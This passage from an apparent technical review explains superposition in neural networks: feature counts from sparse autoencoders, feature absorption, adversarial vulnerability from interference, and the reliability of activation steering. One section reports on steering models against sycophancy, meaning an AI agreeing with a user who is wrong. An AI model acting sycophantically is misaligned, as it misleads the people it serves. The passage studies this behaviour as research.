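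The paper uses these overlaps to explain why loss falls regularly as models grow. In its toy model, a tied ReLU autoencoder with features of different frequencies, the effect of width $d$ on loss depends on how much superposition the network uses. With little superposition, most of the loss comes from features the network has dropped, so the loss depends on how common those features are. If the network stores every feature, most of the loss comes from overlaps and falls roughly as $1/d$, unless the frequencies are very uneven. Token frequencies in real text are in the range where the toy model predicts $1/d$.

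To test this prediction, the researchers fitted language models' losses with

$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part that does not depend on model size. The best exponent was $0.91 \pm 0.04$, and published results for the Chinchilla models imply $0.88 \pm 0.06$. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes 47% of the first term, compared with 50% if the loss followed $1/d$ exactly.

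The agreement is good, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Random directions have the same mean squared overlap, so the measurement shows that token directions are spread fairly evenly, not that training has arranged them to reduce interference. Wider models also usually have more layers, and the researchers have to assume that the loss from processing in those layers falls at a similar rate. They cite an earlier theory that predicts a loss proportional to $1/d$ without any overlap, because parameters average out independent noise. However, they consider this theory relevant mainly to models with spare capacity. A stronger test would change the overlaps at a fixed width and measure the loss. In the toy model, networks with more superposition had a lower loss at the same width.

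### Counting effective features

Token directions reveal little about features in the middle layers. Researchers usually estimate these features with sparse autoencoders. Each unit of a sparse autoencoder, called a latent, has a reading direction that determines how active it is and a writing direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Training penalises reconstruction errors and, in the standard version, the total activation of the latents, so that only a few are active at once.

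Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn these activations into a count. They calculate each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs, and from these shares the number of effective features $F$:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer. Four latents with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one has 70% of the activation and the others 10% each, $F$ is only about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry its features without interference. A $\psi$ above 1 then means that the layer compresses them with some loss.

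Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on 100 toy networks with 20 features and five neurons. Values calculated from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values from the networks' own weights. But the absolute count depends on the settings. With a weak sparsity penalty, it kept growing as the dictionary grew, because the sparse autoencoder split features into finer pieces. They therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with the same settings.

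Some of the paper's results agree with the toy models. Small networks that reverse or sort short sequences never went above $\psi = 1$. Compressing them further made them fail at the task instead of using superposition, probably because these tasks need most features on every input. Dropout reduced the effective feature count by up to half, perhaps because storing each feature in several neurons leaves room for fewer features. In Pythia-70M, MLP layers had the highest counts and attention layers the lowest. In one MLP layer, about 21,000 latents were active at some point, but the effective count is given as 5,600 in the paper's text and about 10,000 in its chart.

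The formula does not use the latents' directions. Two latents count the same whether their directions are orthogonal, opposite or nearly identical, so $\psi$ does not measure the size or sign of the interference. Measuring those requires comparing the directions themselves, and sparse autoencoders can get the directions wrong.

### Merged and absorbed features

A sparse autoencoder with too few latents merges correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with two orthogonal features and a single latent. When the features were independent, the latent learned the first one exactly. When the second occurred only together with the first, the latent's direction tilted towards the second. When the two were negatively correlated, it tilted away from the second.

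Tilting a latent from the first feature towards the second can reduce the reconstruction error. Suppose the first feature is present alone in 30% of inputs, both are present in 10%, and there are no biases. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second completely, so the expected squared error is 0.1. Tilting it by 17 degrees adds a small error when the first feature is alone but recovers part of the second when both are present, and the expected error falls to 0.07. The latent now has a cosine of 0.29 with the second feature, although the true feature directions are orthogonal.

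If a latent in a sparse autoencoder has merged two features, it should lose the extra one when that feature gets a latent of its own. To test this, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2b and continued training. They measured how far the old latents' writing directions moved along those of the new latents, beyond what random directions would explain. The movement was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but still above zero with 65,536. In a separate test with a single added latent, the new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets.

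Adding latents worsens another problem, feature absorption, as Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption*. The word "short" always starts with S, so a "short" feature never occurs without a "starts with S" feature. Let the "starts with S" direction $w_1$ and the "short" direction $w_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors. In a faithful dictionary, one latent reads and writes along $w_1$, and the other reads and writes along $w_2$. In an absorbing dictionary, the first latent reads along $w_1 - w_2$ and writes along $w_1$, while the second reads along $w_2$ and writes along $w_1 + w_2$.

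| Token | Hidden state | Faithful latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | $w_1$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | $w_1 + w_2$ | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| "dog" | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all three hidden states exactly, but the total activation for "short" is 2 in the faithful dictionary and 1 in the absorbing one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the absorbing dictionary, in which the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". Many sparse autoencoders require writing directions of length one, which raises the absorbing dictionary's total to 1.41, still less than 2.

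The model's true directions for "short" and "starts with S" are orthogonal, but the absorbing dictionary's writing directions for them have a cosine of 0.71. Mistaking these writing directions for the model's feature directions would lead to the false conclusion that "short" strongly reinforces "starts with S" through interference. In this example, comparing each latent's reading direction with the other's writing direction reveals the mistake, because both inner products are zero. This comparison is less useful for merged features, because merging tilts the reading and writing directions together.

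Absorption also occurs in language models. In one sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a latent responded to most tokens that start with S but not to "short". A latent for "short" was active instead, and it wrote about as much along the "starts with S" direction as the general latent normally would. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect if the latent's "starts with S" component had already been removed. Absorption appeared in every language-model sparse autoencoder tested, and there was more of it in wider and sparser ones.

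No dictionary width therefore avoids both absorption and the merging of features. "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries merge more features. In the 2025 study, giving the inner dictionaries less weight improved several benchmark scores but eliminated neither problem.

A sparse autoencoder can score well on evaluations without having learned the correct directions. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. A large overlap between two directions in a dictionary is therefore only a reason to look for interference in the model, for example by changing one feature and measuring the effect on the other.

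### Small input changes that add up

If interference affects behaviour, it should cause predictable mistakes. Most tests have used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. Elhage and colleagues linked these to superposition in their toy models but hesitated to say how much superposition explains in practice, because there are other good explanations.

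With 100,000 random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions, tiny changes to many features could add up to a large change in the readout of another. Suppose someone could raise or lower each feature separately by 0.001. If the signs were random, these changes would typically shift the readout of one further feature by about 0.005. If every sign were chosen to raise that readout, it would rise by about 1.2, which is more than the feature itself would contribute at full strength.

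Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They varied the sparsity of the features, which changes how many a network stores. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. The dip may occur because each feature in a pair overlaps with only one other, so interference from many features cannot add up. Sparsity also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks with sparser features look less vulnerable.

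Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted which features an alteration would change when it succeeded in fooling a network. In the classifiers they studied, each class has an output direction, as each token does in a language model. The correct class in their toy task is the one with the most evidence in the input, so they could check that an alteration had not changed the correct answer. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions were orthogonal and none of 1,000 attempts to fool it succeeded. With a third as many dimensions, successful alterations had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with the ones predicted from the overlaps between directions.

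The overlaps also explained why an input that fools one network often fools another. A change that interferes constructively with the wrong class in one network can interfere destructively in a network whose feature directions are arranged differently. When features were independent, networks trained from different random seeds arranged them differently, and only 5% of the alterations that fooled one network also fooled a second. When correlations linked all the features in a circle, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of the alterations transferred.

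For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, with a narrow layer before the output. An alteration that made a network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. Across the other eight classes, predicted and observed side effects correlated at 0.89 with a two-dimensional narrow layer and at 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Part of the high correlation follows from the narrowness alone, because with two dimensions every change in the ten scores is a mixture of the same two patterns. But in networks without the narrow layer, the correlation also rose from 0.14 to 0.79 when stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions they effectively used from 29 to 6.

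Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The image experiments support only the narrower claim that overlaps between features shape successful alterations, because the experiments do not measure how much of the vulnerability would remain without those overlaps.

### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to altered inputs, training them to resist such inputs might reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis found this reduction in toy networks, where those trained partly on altered inputs stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks at the same sparsity. The networks trained on altered inputs were often more robust than their features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably also affects robustness.

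Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that robust training drops fragile features, leaving fewer to store. In a toy network with 100 features, 30 had values of up to 6 and the other 70 had values of up to 0.2. Robust training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100.

The experiment shows clearly which features were dropped but makes the result almost inevitable. The allowed alteration was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, which is five times the largest value of a weak feature. An alteration of that size could swamp a weak feature even if its direction overlapped with no other. Elimadi also reports that the remaining features tend towards antipodal pairs, but this is hard to interpret because the published formula for interference compares hidden dimensions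 instead of features.

The evidence from real networks conflicts. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that differed in robustness. The more robust versions were easier to reconstruct with the same number of active latents, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but a robust network might discard detail, which would make its hidden states easier to reconstruct even if its features had never overlapped.

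Bereska and colleagues found that robust training can also increase the number of effective features. In small image classifiers, the count as much as doubled on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep layers. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and forces out existing features when it doesn't.

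The two groups used different images and different measures. Neither reconstruction error nor the spread of activation measures overlap directly. A robust network could store more features in directions that interfere less, or a sparse autoencoder could split the same features more finely. Applying both measures to the same robust networks would show whether the disagreement comes from the networks or the measures.

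## What adding a steering vector changes, and how reliably

Researchers can change a model's hidden states directly by adding a steering vector to the residual stream while the model runs. If the vector points along a direction for cheerfulness, the model should write more cheerfully. The vector also overlaps with the directions of other features, so it changes their readouts too. The size of these changes is easy to calculate at the layer where the vector is added. But the effect on behaviour depends on the later layers, and it varies a lot between behaviours and even between prompts.

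### From two averages to one vector

Most steering vectors are a difference of means. An experimenter collects texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not, records the model's hidden states at one layer, and subtracts the second average from the first:

$$d = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}, \qquad s = \frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

The experimenter steers the model by adding $a\,s$ to the hidden state, where $s$ is the steering vector and $a$ is the strength. A negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour.

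A popular version, contrastive activation addition, uses questions with two answers, A and B, only one of which shows the behaviour. The experimenter runs the model once with each letter as its answer, records the hidden state at the letter, and averages the differences over many questions. The letter that marks the behaviour varies at random so that the vector does not simply represent "answer A".

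### The shift in every readout

In the readout equation of Shi and colleagues, steering adds one more term to the signal, cross-talk and residual:

$$(h + a\,s)\cdot v_i = h\cdot v_i + a\,(s\cdot v_i)$$

The new term does not depend on the input. Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions, all readout directions have length one, and the strength is 8:

| Readout direction | Cosine with the steering vector | Shift |
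|---|---|---|
| The intended feature | 1 | +8 |
| A feature with positive overlap | 0.4 | +3.2 |
| A feature with negative overlap | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| A typical unrelated feature | ±0.016 | ±0.13 |

A shift of 0.13 hardly matters for one feature, but the stream may hold 100,000 features. If their directions are random, the shifts are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.125, so about three features rise by more than 0.5. Doubling the strength to 16 doubles the intended shift but raises that number to about 2,300. If later layers treat a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5, this means about 700 times as many false positives.

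The larger shifts can be welcome. If someone adds a "December" vector to get winter stories, the vector also raises the readout of "Christmas", which they may want.

### Contaminated vectors

So far, $s$ has been exactly the direction of the intended feature. In practice, a difference of means contains every feature whose average value differs between the two sets of texts:

$$d \approx \sum_j \left(\bar f_j^{+} - \bar f_j^{-}\right) w_j$$

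Suppose the cheerful texts also contain more exclamation marks, so that the two sets differ by 1 in the average value of the cheerfulness feature and by 0.5 in that of the exclamation-mark feature. If the two features' directions are at right angles, the steering vector has a cosine of 0.89 with cheerfulness and 0.45 with exclamation marks, and adding it at a strength of 8 raises the two readouts by 7.2 and 3.6. The second increase comes from the choice of texts, although it looks like interference between overlapping features. Better-matched texts would remove it, but they would not remove an overlap between the model's own feature directions.

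Small samples also add noise to the vector. With $n$ independent examples in each set, the squared length of $d$ is on average the true squared length plus $T/n$, where $T$ is the total variance of the hidden states within the two sets. Suppose the true squared length is 1 and $T$ is 50. With 10 examples, the squared length is about 6, and the vector has a cosine of only about 0.41 with the true difference. With 100 examples, the squared length is about 1.5 and the cosine about 0.82, so the vector is about half as long but closer to the true direction.

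Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, saw the same pattern when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to punctuation habits. With more training examples, the raw difference between the two sets shrank but steering improved. Vectors from larger samples also worked at greater strengths before text quality collapsed.

### The range of usable strengths

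A common measure of side effects is the KL divergence, which tells how far a model's output probabilities move, on prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour. For small strengths, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, approximate it as

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,a^2\; s^\top F s$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information, here for changes in the hidden state instead of the logits. The intended effect grows in proportion to $a$ and the side effect in proportion to $a^2$, so doubling the strength buys twice the effect for four times the disturbance. Measurements fit this picture. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, added unnormalised differences of means for 27 concepts to Gemma-2-2B, and their lengths had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the KL divergence on unrelated prompts.

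Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20 and used a language model to score the answers. For most behaviours, the trait score rose and then fell as strength increased, while the coherence and relevance scores fell throughout, almost to zero at the largest strengths. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 for answers produced by prompting for the same behaviour.

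The readout equation explains why quality drops but not why the trait itself weakens, because the intended readout keeps rising with $a$. The trait may weaken because later layers respond badly to hidden states unlike any in training, or because the text becomes too garbled to express anything.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) is the main benchmark for steering. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and steers the models towards each concept while they answer ordinary instructions. A language model gives every answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer with a 0 for any of them gets 0. For each concept, *AxBench* chooses the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and tests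 it on the other half.

The benchmark also measures how well each method detects a concept in text. Detection scores run from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains a vector for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
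| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A linear probe detects concepts as well as a difference of means does but steers much worse. This makes sense if the directions for reading and writing a feature differ. A probe learns a readout direction, which may tilt away from the feature's own direction to avoid interference from other features, as the "cat" readout avoided the "happy" direction. Adding the readout direction to the stream also adds this tilt, along with anything else that helped the probe classify.

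The sparse autoencoders scored low partly because of how their latents were labeled. Wu and colleagues used automatic descriptions, which tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also screened the latents with a score from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that estimates a latent's influence on the output. On Gemma-2-9B, the selected latents steered about as well for several of the sites as LoRA had in AxBench, but overall they still steered less well than prompting.

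Part of this gain may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with tags such as "baseball" than with the automatic labels. But the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their automatic labels, so some latents are better for steering than others. Using more of them doesn't always help. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), no selection method improved steadily as the experimenters added more of its top-ranked latents.

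### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average score can hide prompts on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on individual prompts from 40 datasets, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each prompt, they varied the vector's strength and measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The slope of this difference against strength is the prompt's steerability. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the prompts, meaning the vector made the behaviour less likely on those prompts.

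A steering vector that shifts every readout by a constant can still push some prompts towards a behaviour and others away from it. One possible reason is that the later layers respond differently to different prompts. The effect can also occur without any nonlinearity. Suppose that each unit of steering strength raises the logit difference in favour of the behaviour by 1, but the vector also contains a leftover "answer A" direction that favours A over B by 1.5 per unit. The logit difference in favour of the behaviour then rises by 2.5 per unit when A marks the behaviour and falls by 0.5 when B does. If B marks the behaviour in half of the prompts, that half moves the wrong way.

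Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind. Many vectors worked better when the desired answer was A, others when it was B, and in datasets with yes-or-no answers, vectors often worked better when it was "Yes". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Simple contamination doesn't fully explain them, because the training questions were balanced between the letters, which should cancel any "answer A" direction.

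*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested steering vectors in Llama 2 using different types of training prompts. Every type raised the average logit difference, but 29% to 43% of individual samples moved in the wrong direction.

Steering vectors transferred fairly well to new prompts. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, steerability with and without these instructions had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer was better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a problem in practice, because people often steer a model to get behaviour it would not otherwise show. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy in the other, with a correlation of 0.77. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the behaviour or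 its training data.

### When separation predicts success

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for properties of the training data that predict how reliably a vector steers, using 36 of these multiple-choice datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. Two measures predicted more reliable steering. One is agreement, the average cosine between the difference for each question and the steering vector. The other is how well the vector separates hidden states with the behaviour from those without it, measured as the distance between the two groups along the vector relative to their spread.

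Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|d\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two averages, and the denominator is the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model. Bas and Novak, by contrast, found no relationship between separation and success across their 50 behaviours. The word "separation" means something different in their study:

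| Study | Measure of separation | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | Distance between groups along the vector, relative to spread | Change in logit difference | Predicts success |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Squared distance between averages, relative to variance | Change in logit difference | Correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Bas and Novak | Difference between groups, without regard to spread | Average trait score in written answers | Correlation of −0.045 |

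Dividing the difference between averages by the spread can reverse a ranking. If one behaviour's averages are 10 apart with a spread of 10 and another's are 4 apart with a spread of 1, the first has the larger raw difference but the second is far better separated. A bad vector can also be long, as the vector from 10 examples showed. Bas and Novak describe their measurement inconsistently, in one place as a difference between hidden states and in another as a difference between the judge's trait scores for the two sets of training answers. If they measured trait scores, their result is not evidence about the geometry of the hidden states.

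The two findings also use different measures of success. One uses a slope, which measures how much the vector changes the model. The other uses an average trait score, which can be high for a behaviour the model already shows without steering. The findings are therefore compatible. A difference that is large relative to the noise is a good guide to success, at least for multiple-choice questions, even though a large raw difference is not. Nobody seems to have tried this normalised measure on the 50 behaviours, which would show whether it also works for free text.

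### A synthetic test of overlap

Why does the signal-to-noise ratio predict steerability? Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states in which they knew the true feature direction $v_0$:

$$x = \alpha\,v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\beta_i v_i$$

The value $\alpha$ comes from one distribution for positive examples and another for negative ones. At any one time, $k$ of the other features are active, with random values unrelated to the behaviour. The researchers varied $k$ and $\epsilon$, the largest overlap between any two feature directions. They computed a steering vector by difference of means and measured its cosine similarity with $v_0$.

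The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this cosine, −0.33 with the number of active features, and −0.01 with the largest overlap. The difference of means therefore seems to recover the right direction from well-separated datasets, however strongly the most similar features overlap.

The first correlation follows almost directly from the calculation for small samples, in which the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about $1/\sqrt{1 + 1/(n\cdot\text{SNR})}$ if the SNR uses the true difference. An SNR of 0.02 gives a cosine of 0.41 for 10 examples and 0.82 for 100, as before. The other features' random values have the same average in both groups, so they add noise to the vector but don't shift it consistently in any direction.

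The finding that overlap matters little is less general than it looks. The largest overlap in a dictionary may be between two features unrelated to $v_0$. The test also leaves out correlated features, such as cheerfulness and exclamation marks, whose averages differ between the two groups and which contaminate the vector however many examples there are. Because no model processes the artificial hidden states, the test cannot measure side effects. It therefore shows that overlap need not spoil the *estimation* of a steering vector, but does not show that overlap is harmless during steering.

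### Choosing a layer

Even a well-estimated vector can fail if it enters at the wrong layer. Billa predicts where steering will work with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer. For a set of prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", the measure $A_{\text{lin}}$ is the share of prompts on which the correct token already comes first. Billa also trains a small MLP to correct the hidden state before the same readout, which gives a second accuracy, $A_{\text{mlp}}$. Together they define three regimes:

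- If both accuracies are low, Billa considers the concept absent at that layer and expects all steering methods to fail.
- If only $A_{\text{mlp}}$ is high, the information is present but not yet in a form the output matrix can read. A difference of means should fail, although other methods might work.
- If $A_{\text{lin}}$ is high, a difference of means should work.

In each of five models, the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 23 or 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Part of this correlation comes from pairs that score near zero on both measures. Among pairs with $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, it fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed above 0.8 in the other three models. In one demonstration, adding a vector from "London" to "Paris" at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B made the model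 place Big Ben in Paris, while the same method at layer 13, the middle of the model, changed nothing.

The measurements don't quite establish Billa's claim that the second regime is nonlinear. A feature can be encoded linearly, but along a direction that the output matrix does not read until a later layer has moved the feature. A learned linear correction of the logit lens made detection possible two to five layers earlier, but a gap remained, so at least some of the information may require a nonlinear step.

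Late layers also have a built-in advantage on this task. Just before the output, the hidden states of prompts about to be answered with "Paris" differ from others mainly along the output direction for "Paris", and adding that direction raises the token's logit directly. For broader behaviours, however, Tan and colleagues got their best results at layer 13 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen, so choosing a layer by testing one-token answers may give the wrong layer for traits such as honesty.

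Billa then grouped the prompts on which the model failed to give the intended answer, using five measurements per prompt. Four types emerged, with shares that varied between the three sets of prompts large enough to analyse:

| Failure type | Share of failures | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The hidden state points away from the steering vector |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | Measurements match those of successful prompts, and the correct token ranks second to fifth |
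| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | Small random changes have large effects on the output |
| Low engagement | About 10% | The hidden state hardly responds to the concept or to small changes |

Billa attributes the most common type of failure to missing knowledge, meaning that the model does not represent the concept for that prompt. But the hidden state would also point away from the vector if the concept had a different direction in that context, or if interference from other features outweighed a weak signal. The groups come from automatic clustering, so they describe how failures look but don't establish their causes.

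### Would another vector have done the same?

A steering vector can also appear to work simply because any large enough disturbance changes a model's answers, and some of the changes will resemble the intended behaviour. Researchers usually control for this by adding random vectors of the same length. Luo and colleagues argue that matching length is unfair because the model is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. SteerCheck instead scales each vector to produce the same KL divergence, about 0.1, on neutral prompts.

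They tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They compared it with three kinds of alternative, 320 of each:

1. Random directions.
2. Random directions within the eight dimensions along which the hidden states vary most.
3. Vectors from the same training pairs, but with the sign of each pair's difference flipped at random before averaging.

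The real steering vector moved the logit difference by 4.23 towards the non-sycophantic answer. Random directions moved it by 1.12 on average, 26.5% as much. Their cosines with the real vector had a standard deviation of 0.014, as expected in the model's 5,120 dimensions, so they barely overlapped with it. Overlap would not explain the average anyway, because random directions are as likely to point against the real vector as along it, so the effects of overlap should cancel. Adding a random direction probably disturbs the model in a general way that weakens whatever makes it agree with the user.

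Grouping all 960 alternatives by their cosine with the real vector shows how effect and overlap are related:

| Cosine with the real vector | Effect, relative to the real vector |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A vector with a cosine of only 0.30 achieves almost three-quarters of the effect. This overstates what overlap alone contributes, because a direction that disturbs neutral text less is applied at greater strength, and because the groups mix different kinds of vector. Even so, beating random directions is weak evidence of having found *the* direction of a behaviour, because many quite different vectors would beat them too.

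Flipping signs at random is a stricter control, and the real vector did not pass it at the 1% level that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. Four of the 320 flipped vectors had a larger effect, and all four closely resembled the real one, with cosines above 0.80. A quarter of the flipped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. These similarities arise because the differences for individual pairs share a common direction. Random signs rarely cancel it exactly, and rescaling the average then magnifies what remains. The control is therefore hard to pass even for a vector that captures the behaviour well, and Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines along with the result.

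Vectors that make a model continue English text in French passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a vector against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three results held when the statistical assumptions were relaxed slightly.

Luo and colleagues applied anti-sycophancy vectors to 64 facts, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. On multiple-choice measures, the vectors improved results in all four combinations of model and measure when the user was wrong, but worsened them in three of the four when the user was right. The vectors seem to make the model contradict the user rather than tell the truth. The usual test includes only users who are wrong, so this would have looked like success. The results differed for written answers, where human raters found that DeepSeek corrected more errors without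 a significant loss when the user was right, while Qwen hardly improved.

### Overlap, curved representations and missing information

Overlap explains side effects well. Every strong vector shifts thousands of other readouts, and longer vectors disturb unrelated text more, as expected. Overlap explains less convincingly why some vectors fail to produce the behaviour at all. At the layer where the vector is added, overlap shifts a given readout by the same amount for every prompt, so it cannot by itself make the vector help on one prompt and backfire on another. It could do so indirectly if the shift pushes only some prompts across a threshold in a later layer.

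Braun concludes that steering is unreliable because a single direction poorly approximates a behaviour that the model represents nonlinearly. For example, suppose hidden states lie on a circle of radius 1 and the target is at 90°, the point $(0, 1)$. The correct change is $(-1, 1)$ for a hidden state at 0° and $(1, 1)$ for one at 180°. These changes are perpendicular, and adding their average, $(0, 1)$, takes neither hidden state to the target. Training differences like these would agree poorly even without interference from other features. However, agreement is also low when the data are noisy or when a dataset mixes several behaviours with different directions, so Braun's measurements are consistent with a curved representation but don't rule out these other explanations.

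Missing information probably explains some failures that look like poor steering. Bas and Novak found that steering matched prompting for personality traits, scoring 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9 for prompting. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. A prompt that names Curie lets the model retrieve facts about her, whereas a vector added at one middle layer may shift the style without triggering that retrieval. They steered only at layer 15, so another layer might have worked better.

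Editing the vector could help distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could identify the readouts that a steering vector disturbs most, remove the vector's components along them, and restore its original effect on the intended readout. If interference causes the failures, the edited vector should backfire on fewer prompts. If the representation is curved, editing should help little, but a vector that depends on the starting activation should work. If the information is missing at that layer, neither change should help.

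## Steering by rotating or rescaling the hidden state

Adding a steering vector shifts a readout by the same amount at every token, but the next layer normalises the hidden state before using it. The vector's effect on that layer therefore depends on how far it rotates the hidden state, and a given vector rotates a long hidden state less than a short one. Several newer methods set the angle directly and keep the length fixed. They work well at moderate strengths, but keeping the length fixed is a poor choice for large rotations.

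### Norm, concept score and remaining direction

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, describe a hidden state $h$ relative to a steering direction $s$ of length one. The norm $r$ is the length of $h$. The concept score $c$ is the cosine between $h$ and $s$. The remaining direction $v$ is a unit vector along whatever is left of $h$ after removing the part along $s$:

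$$h = r\left(c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;v\right)$$

Almost everything else that the model has stored at the token is in $v$. The methods they compare all move $h$ within the plane of $s$ and $v$:

| Method | New hidden state | Keeps the norm | Same score at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $h + a\,s$ | No | No |
| Addition, norm restored | $r\,(h+a\,s)/\lVert h+a\,s\rVert$ | Yes | No |
| Rotation by a fixed angle $\Delta$ | $r\,(\cos\theta'\,s+\sin\theta'\,v)$ | Yes | No |
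| Addition to a target score $g$ | $h + a\,s$, with a separate $a$ for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a target score $g$ | $r\,(g\,s+\sqrt{1-g^2}\,v)$ | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation with rescaling | $b\,r\,(g\,s+\sqrt{1-g^2}\,v)$ | Only if $b=1$ | Yes |

In the third row, $\theta'$ is the original angle $\arccos c$ minus $\Delta$, or zero if that would be negative. In the fourth, the strength that reaches the target is

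$$a = r\left(\frac{g\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-g^2}} - c\right)$$

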